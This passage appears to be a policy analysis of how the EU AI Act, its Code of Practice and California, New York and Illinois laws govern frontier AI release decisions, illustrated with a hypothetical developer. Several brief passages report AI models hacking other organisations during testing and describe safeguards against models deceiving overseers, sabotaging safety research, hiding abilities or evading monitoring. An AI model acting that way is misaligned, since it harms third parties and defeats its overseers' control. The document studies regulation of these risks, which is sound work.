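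Suppose that Ellerby makes a smaller model, Ellerby 3 Mini, and uses Ellerby 3 as the reference for biological risk. It has to show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the small model to cause biological harm;
- the small model scores no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

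If the small model qualifies, Ellerby need not have independent evaluators test it for biological risk before release, or give them free access for that purpose afterwards. Ellerby also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk Ellerby has identified, the six-monthly updates are not required either. Ellerby must still judge whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model qualifies. If the reference model loses its status, Ellerby has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

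This exemption makes sense for a weaker copy of a model that a company has examined thoroughly. It is harder to defend for models released before 10 July 2025, which can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process. Small improvements could also add up, with each new model counting as similar to the one before it and then becoming the reference for the next, until the latest was much more capable than the last one that outsiders had tested. The requirement that there be no other reasonable grounds for concern should prevent obvious abuse, but the signatory makes that assessment too.

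### How close a Model Report comes to a safety case

The ten Commitments do not use the term "safety case", but a Model Report contains most of the same material. It has counterparts to all four of Buhl and colleagues' parts of a safety case. The description of the model's versions and expected uses gives the scope, the signatory's acceptance criteria provide the objective, the justification under Measure 7.2 is the argument, and the test results are the evidence. The report also states the conditions under which the justification would fail, which a good safety case should include.

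The Code partly addresses the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concern only the finished model. Signatories must assess risks throughout development and have a framework before release, so a company cannot comply just by writing a persuasive document in the final week before release.

The biggest gap between a Model Report and a safety case is in the structure of the argument. In a safety case, Ellerby would have to show that the 100 tasks represent the work of a real attacker, that its red team was about as skilled as the attackers it fears, and that 40 hours of effort would deter them. A Model Report must contain much of the information needed to argue these points, including the company's model of how harm could occur and its assumptions about use. But Measure 7.2 does not require the company to connect this information in a step-by-step argument. Ellerby might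 send the AI Office two scores, two margins and a paragraph in which it declares the results acceptable. Whether that would count as a "detailed justification" is open to interpretation.

The Code also does not require signatories to list and answer defeaters, the reasons their own argument might fail, though they must describe uncertainties and the limitations of their safeguards. Nancy Leveson's worry about confirmation bias therefore applies to Model Reports, especially as the company has already made its decision when it submits one. The company also does not have to convince a reviewer before the release.

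### How the drafts changed

The Commission published three drafts before the final text. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes the first, from November 2024. Under that draft, companies would have had to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable" level. They would have decided whether to proceed with each model based on a report that set out the conditions for doing so.

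The later drafts show who would have controlled the standard and the decision. The European Commission published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company define an unacceptable tier? | Yes, for every identified risk | Yes, for a selected list of risks | No, but one tier must lie above the model |
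| What must guide its choice of tiers? | Best practice, international approaches and any AI Office guidance | Recognised best practice or any AI Office guidance | The tiers must be appropriate, and the company must justify them |
| When must it hold a model back? | When the conditions in its own framework are met | When it deems the risk unacceptable | Unless it has determined that the risk is acceptable |
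| Must it consider reducing risks that are already acceptable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it need outside approval? | No | No | No |

The December 2024 draft gave developers less control over the acceptance criterion. Where possible, companies were to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and to follow any AI Office guidance on choosing the unacceptable level. With a common scale, the AI Office could have seen at once that Ellerby's limit was higher than a competitor's. In March 2025 the drafters removed the common scale because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers differently. The final text also drops the specific duty to follow guidance on tiers. Under a recital, signatories should still interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the AI Office could perhaps regain some influence over the criterion.

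The developer still decided whether a model's risks were acceptable. The second draft of the code required companies to disclose whether outsiders would have a say in their decisions, but its drafters clarified, after comments on the first draft, that companies did not need outside involvement or authorisation. They also dropped a requirement that the report to the AI Office match the one the company used internally. Some respondents had warned that this requirement might lead company lawyers to insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it.

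Other changes weakened the argument developers must make. The second draft called for a "clear chain of reasoning" between the evidence and the company's safety claims, which is close to the definition of a safety case. The final text asks only for a detailed justification. The required safety margin also changed, from "considerable" in the December draft to "sufficiently wide" in the March draft and "appropriate" in the final July text.

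The final text also dropped the March draft's requirement that a company consider whether to further reduce a risk it had found acceptable before proceeding. That requirement was a mild version of the British rule that operators must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. Without it, Ellerby can stop work on its safeguards once they pass the 40-hour test, even if a cheap extra filter would double the time.

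The duty to stop became firmer, however. In the March draft, a company's comparison of the risk with its criteria only had to "inform" its decision to proceed, in the words of the European Commission's summary of the commitments, although a separate Measure required action if the company deemed the risk unacceptable. Under the final July text, a signatory may proceed only after finding that the risk is acceptable. If Ellerby's tests had been inconclusive about which tier its model was in, it could have argued under the March wording that it had never deemed the risk unacceptable. Under the July wording, it would have to wait until it could find the risk acceptable.

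On the final text alone, a signatory breaks its commitments if it releases a model whose risks it has not found acceptable, or if it doesn't give the AI Office proper reasons for its finding. A signatory that chooses a lenient standard and applies it faithfully is much harder to fault, because someone would have to show that its risk tiers or safety margin were not "appropriate". The Code doesn't assign anyone outside the company to decide that before release. If the AI Office disagrees with the signatory, its options depend on its powers under the AI Act.

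## What the European Commission can do when it disagrees with the developer

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, including companies that have not signed the voluntary Code of Practice. The company must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure.

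The terms "acceptable risk" and "Model Report" come from the Code and do not appear in Article 55. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. A company that releases a dangerous model after a careless assessment may have broken Article 55, but the European Commission then has to establish that it did. The AI Office does this work, and the Act treats the Office and the Commission as the same body.

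### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same commitments on release as the others. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. According to TechInformed, no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the current list.

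Signatories can expect lighter supervision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code says that enforcement will focus on whether they follow it. Under Article 55, a company that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The FAQ suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also says that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to models. If Ellerby had not signed, it would not have needed risk tiers, but it would have had to show that its alternative was adequate. A signatory can withdraw at any time and would then be in the same position as a company that had not signed.

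The Code states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under Article 56, the Commission can approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, but the Commission still describes it as a voluntary tool.

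### Four powers

The duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Act gives the Commission four main powers.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| *Article 91* | When it needs information to assess whether a company complies | Request documents and explanations |
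| *Article 92* | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model, or have independent experts test it |
| *Article 93* | When "necessary and appropriate"; for safeguards against systemic risk, only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Request safeguards, or request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| *Article 101* | When a company intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, or fails to comply with a request under the other three articles | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

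The Commission could request much more information than Ellerby's Model Report contains. It could ask for the full records of the red team's 100 hours of attacks on the safeguards, if it needed them to judge whether Ellerby had complied. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer even if the model turns out to be safe.

An evaluation lets the Commission check a justification without relying on the company's own tests. Under Article 92, the Commission can go straight to an evaluation when investigating a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking a rule. It only has to consult the AI Board first, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate in sequence. A formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can trigger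 an evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect that August, lets evaluators request the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the company's employees have. Evaluators can also make the company turn off logging that would record what they do, so that it can't see the test questions and prepare its next model for them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous year.

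Article 93 uses the word "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer to add safeguards. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This seems a more likely outcome than a recall for a company like Ellerby, which might agree to add another filter and stricter identity checks and keep its model on the market.

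The maximum fine depends on the company's annual turnover. If Ellerby had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, it would be €15 million. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must also take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

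Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55. The Commission therefore has no express power to tell Ellerby to redo a poor risk assessment. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or fine Ellerby for breaking Article 55. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 94* of its online guide, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce "the obligations" without excluding any. That supports a broader reading, but a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot add a power that the article lacks.

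The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the sole condition that doing so is "necessary and appropriate". On paper, it can therefore recall a model more easily than it can request a new safeguard. But EU authorities must act proportionately, so a court would probably expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall.

### Stopping a model before release

The Commission's clearest power to stop a release is in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, not in the Act itself. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a *prima facie* finding that the company has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. It does not have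 to open formal proceedings first.

Whether a company can infringe Article 55 before it releases a model is disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If so, Ellerby could not infringe Article 55 while still testing its model, and the Commission would have no infringement to base an order on. The Commission's power to issue orders would still cover a model that its developer already sold in America and was about to bring to Europe, since that model is no longer just a research project.

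There are also good arguments that the duties start earlier. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the point at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company can argue in its notification that the model poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, which could be months before release. The rejection does not itself delay the release.

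Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 neither expressly grants this power nor excludes it, so whether the Commission has it probably depends on how far the research exemption extends.

A company could also challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions of the Act, one on how to conduct evaluations and the other on procedures for fines. Neither mentions stopping a release. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, and that an interim order only does so sooner. Even if the order were valid, Article 101 does not list disobeying one as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to treat the disobedience as some other breach of the Act to impose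 one.

Timing is a more practical obstacle. Before the release, the AI Office should have Ellerby's safety framework but perhaps not its Model Report. It could object to the limit of 70 tasks, but it might not know that the model had completed 62. Without the Model Report, it would need a whistleblower, a serious incident during testing or test results from another source to make a case against that particular model.

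A developer's internal use of a model may also count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that used such a model in its own European offices could therefore come under the Act before any customer had access. The rule probably does not apply to a model that a company uses only in California.

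### Rejecting a justification that follows the company's own rules

Suppose Ellerby has released its model and followed its own framework exactly. The AI Office's biologists read the Model Report and conclude that the limit should have been 50 tasks instead of 70. Ellerby would reply that the Code let it choose the limit and that the model is below that limit.

Ellerby would have some support in the law. Article 55 allows companies to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* reproduces a passage of the Act under which companies "should be able to rely" on such codes. The Commission found this Code adequate even though it leaves the acceptance criterion to the company, and it promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the text. It would be awkward for the Commission to call a company negligent for using a method the Commission had endorsed.

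The AI Office could answer that Ellerby has not kept to the Code. If a limit of 70 is not "appropriate", Ellerby has broken its commitments even if it applied the limit faithfully. The Code does not make the company's judgement about what is appropriate final.

The Commission could also argue that keeping to the Code is not enough. Article 55 distinguishes codes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Meeting a harmonised standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity" with the duties that the standard covers, whereas a company that follows a code may only use it to demonstrate compliance. The legislators used the stronger phrase for standards in the same paragraph, so they presumably meant codes to offer less protection. The drafters' statement that adherence is not conclusive evidence supports this reading.

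The Commission's strongest argument is that Articles 92 and 93 do not require a breach. The Commission can evaluate a model because of the risk it poses, and can request safeguards if the results raise a serious and substantiated concern. It would not have to show that Ellerby's limit was inappropriate or that its Model Report was badly argued.

The text therefore better supports the view that the Commission can overrule a signatory's conclusion that a model is safe enough. It is much less clear that the Commission can fine the signatory for reaching that conclusion, because a fine for breaking Article 55 requires intent or negligence. Only the Court of Justice can settle either point.

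If the AI Office's own red team got past Ellerby's safeguards in 20 hours, the model would fail the company's 40-hour rule, and Ellerby would have little to argue about. A dispute over whether the score limit should be 50 or 70 would be harder to settle, because neither the Act nor the Code sets one. The Office would need evidence that a model with a score of 62 helps people make biological weapons. A laboratory trial could provide some, but the one with 153 novices took eight weeks, and Ellerby might have replaced the model before the results were ready.

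Ellerby also has a lighter burden of proof than a British offshore operator, because it can sell its model until the Commission has enough evidence to intervene, unless the Commission stops it sooner with an interim order.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked companies with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

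A company that received no request in this round could still have had the Commission's attention. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission did not send requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. It had been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic since at least July, after models from both companies hacked other organisations during tests.

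The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that developers needed to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The Commission had held these powers for less than six weeks, and Regnier did not announce a plan to use them against a particular model.

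By October the Commission had moved from talks with OpenAI and Anthropic to formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, but did not name the recipients. Insufficient information is one of the two grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, so the Office may have been preparing for one. None of these reports describes an evaluation, an order to change a model or a fine.

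The case could show how far the research exemption extends, because the incidents happened during testing. Lawyers told the press that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was required to report its July incident, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not be reportable. A company might then cause serious harm with an unreleased model without having to tell the AI Office.

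The Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 staff in July, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor companies, though it is unclear whether the two figures overlap. The Office can draw on the Scientific Panel and hire outside evaluators, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Cornelißen reports that by September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also testing one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. These resources may be enough to examine a few models closely, but they are unlikely to be enough to repeat the important tests for every new frontier model.

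### Definitions that the companies write

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, published in Tech Policy Press, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the law, because developers decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. More staff would not solve this problem. Some of the developers' decisions look technical but involve a choice about which mistakes are worse.

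One of her examples is how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused to do a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether it could. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which made it more likely to overestimate the model's abilities than to miss one. Another developer could reasonably count them as failures. If ten of the tasks that Ellerby's model did not complete were refusals, OpenAI's method would raise its score from 62 to 72, and Ellerby's own rules would forbid the release. The AI Office could not compare the two companies' scores unless it knew how each had counted refusals.

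Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make choices about safety. Each developer would then state what it chose and why. She prefers this to having the Office set fixed safety standards, which she considers too optimistic when the technology changes so fast. The disclosures would make lenient choices easier to spot and challenge, but developers would still be the ones making the choices.

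Her criticism applies best to the Code. When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, it can choose its own tests and decide how to count refusals. But it can evaluate only a few models with its present staff, so for most releases it will depend on what the developers report.

The Commission's FAQ on signing the Code, written before her criticism, comes closest to answering it. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance to clarify its concepts. It could use either to narrow what counts as an "appropriate" tier, although companies would have to sign a revised Code again. Article 56 also allows the Commission to write common rules for Article 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. Those rules could include an acceptance criterion that applies to Meta as well as to the signatories, but the Commission would first have to abandon its finding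 that the present Code is adequate.

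## How US state laws hold developers to their own published frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company decides what to promise in its framework. If it breaks a promise, or misleads the public about whether it has kept its promises, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine. None of these laws prohibits companies from releasing a dangerous model, although the legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that would have.

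California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) takes effect the same day but does not require companies to have a framework until 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers offer their models nationwide, including in those states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

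### What the framework must cover

The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Under SB 53, the developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so it is legally required to follow its own policy.

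The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

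SB 53 lists ten topics, and the company must describe how it "approaches" each. Four of them bear most directly on release:

- Thresholds. The company describes how it defines the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", whereas a signatory of the EU Code must define tiers for four kinds of risk.
- The decision to release. The company describes how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively in-house. It does not have to name a level of risk at which it would hold a model back.
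- Internal use. The company describes how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. It also sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- Changes. The company describes what would lead it to update the framework, and reviews the document at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

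New York and Illinois copied most of this text, with some differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the framework duty start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What must the company describe? | How it "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Who receives the internal-use summaries? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency |
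| Must an outsider audit compliance? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large developer must also publish a transparency report on each new model, "before, or concurrently with" its release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of any outside testers, and other steps the company took under its framework. A system card, the technical report that developers usually publish with a model, can serve as the transparency report. A transparency report may fall well short of a safety case, because the company need not explain why the results show that the model is safe enough, or even conclude that it is. Signatories of the EU Code must do both in their Model Reports.

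New York and Illinois do set a legal condition for deployment, since no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement contains the company's names, addresses, owners and contact details, and nothing about the model's safety. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

### How the ban on risky releases disappeared

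California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, *SB 1047*, in 2024. An early version helped prompt Clymer and colleagues to write about safety cases. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have needed a safety protocol. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the tests in that protocol had to establish that the level of risk was "not unreasonable", which is close to requiring a safety case. According to a later analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill also provided for outside audits, a means of shutting models down and a new state agency.

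Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced the following year.

SB 53 has no release ban, and legislators weakened it further before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official summary of an earlier version, which required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire independent auditors from 2030. The final law contains neither requirement. Another Assembly analysis records that the September 2025 amendments also narrowed several types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

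New York came closer to a ban when its legislature passed the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) in June 2025. That version barred a large developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could ask a court to order the company to stop.

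Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December 2025, but only after legislators had reportedly agreed to change it in the new year, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote her explanation that the bill would impose broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". The changes would include frameworks with standardised criteria. Berman and Oberfield also report vigorous negotiations and think business concerns weighed heavily.

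Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that resembles SB 53 and has no release ban. The original was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it. That date fell a few days before she signed the amendment, so the ban may briefly have been in force.

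The amendment also changed which companies the Act covers. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* points out that the original applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue. The original would have covered a new company with a very powerful model and few customers, but the amended Act exempts such a company from the main duties.

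Hochul's objection has some merit. The original Act did not say how much risk was unreasonable, and a developer might have found out only when the attorney general sued. British offshore law uses a similarly general standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", but the regulator applies it before a platform starts work and publishes guidance on what it expects. New York could have set up a similar process or written a more precise standard, but the amendment removed the standard instead.

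The new text is broader in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the text drops the requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. But the definition of harm, which used to limit what a company could release, now determines only what the company must write about and report.

### A model released without its safeguard

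Suppose Ellerby, the invented company from the EU example, publishes a framework in California. In it, the company promises to add a filter on biology questions before releasing any model that can complete 40 or more of its 100 virus tasks. Its model Ellerby 3 completes 62. The filter makes the chatbot slow, so Ellerby releases the model without it. In its transparency report, Ellerby gives the score and states that it followed its framework.

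Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The case would be fairly simple, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", whether or not the model is dangerous. The attorney general would have to prove that Ellerby made the promise, that the model reached the threshold and that the filter was missing. Ellerby has published the first two facts. Outsiders could test for the filter by asking the chatbot about viruses, but they might mistake the model's trained refusals for a filter.

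The evidence would be harder to get if Ellerby had left out the score. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of assessments and results, and lets companies redact trade secrets and security information. Without the score, the attorney general might need a tip from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the relevant risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. The law does not specifically authorize the attorney general to test models, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers.

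Ellerby could face two fines of up to $1 million each, one for breaking its framework and one for a misleading statement about compliance. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That might help Ellerby if the person who wrote the report had good reason to think the filter was on, but it would not excuse the missing filter.

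From 2027, the maximum penalty in New York for the same conduct would be $4 million if a court treated the second breach as a later violation. The EU could fine Ellerby up to €60 million. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day without the filter counts as a new violation, which could greatly change these sums.

A fine would not take the model off the market. SB 53 gives the state no power to recall a model, and the only court orders it mentions protect whistleblowers. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could perhaps ask a court to stop the release under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

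Suppose that Ellerby's executives change "40" to "70" the day before release. The model would no longer need the filter, and Ellerby would appear to comply. The company would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change, so the public might not learn of it until weeks after the release. The attorney general might argue that Ellerby was bound by the version on its website until it published another, but SB 53 does not settle the point. Ellerby's justification could not be materially false or misleading, but it would not have to show that the new limit was safe.

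This rewording would not have protected Ellerby under the RAISE Act as first passed. Whatever its framework said, the company could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Ellerby still would not have needed anyone's approval before release, but a court could have rejected its standard afterwards.

Ellerby could make its own promises harder to withdraw. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the company updates it, so Ellerby could promise a month's public notice before it weakens any safeguard. Weakening one without that notice would then violate the framework. But the law does not require such a promise, and a careful lawyer would probably advise against making it.

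### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company classifies risks and sets out its safeguards.

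OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the company's first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, a model at that level needed special safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

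OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards were not required. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

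The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or fine over the model, so no court has tested OpenAI's reading.

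OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as a misreading. If a court preferred the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own would not be a full defence, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which might count against a company that drafted an unclear promise. But a framework is the company's own document, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting one.

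OpenAI's other defence depends on facts that outsiders can't easily check. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. That uncertainty would count against OpenAI in a safety case, but in a lawsuit under SB 53 the attorney general would have to prove the breach, and might need to show that the model had an ability nobody could measure directly.

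The dispute also shows how much depends on when a company changes its wording. If OpenAI had published its clarification a week earlier, the Midas Project could still have criticised the rule but would have had little basis for accusing the company of breaking it.

### Flexible rules and vague promises

The main argument for this design is that legislators do not yet know what to require. In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency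 is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Rapid change is an argument against fixed technical rules, since a company can revise its own framework as soon as its models or tests improve. It is a weaker argument against a general standard such as "unreasonable risk", which a court can apply to any model.

OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that both approved of Illinois's SB 315. Their support made the laws easier to pass. It may also suggest that the companies did not expect the laws to stop many releases.

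It is unclear how much evidence the laws will produce. California's first annual summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027, and the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in injury or death. The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not count as a loss-of-control incident, because that category also requires injury or death. It could count if a model had deceived OpenAI to evade the company's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. Regulators might therefore learn little from near misses, which have been very useful in offshore safety.

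The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks SB 53 requires too little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it objects that the law sets no minimum for a company's commitments, has no systematic way to check them, and lets a company drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law's minimum requirement is "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

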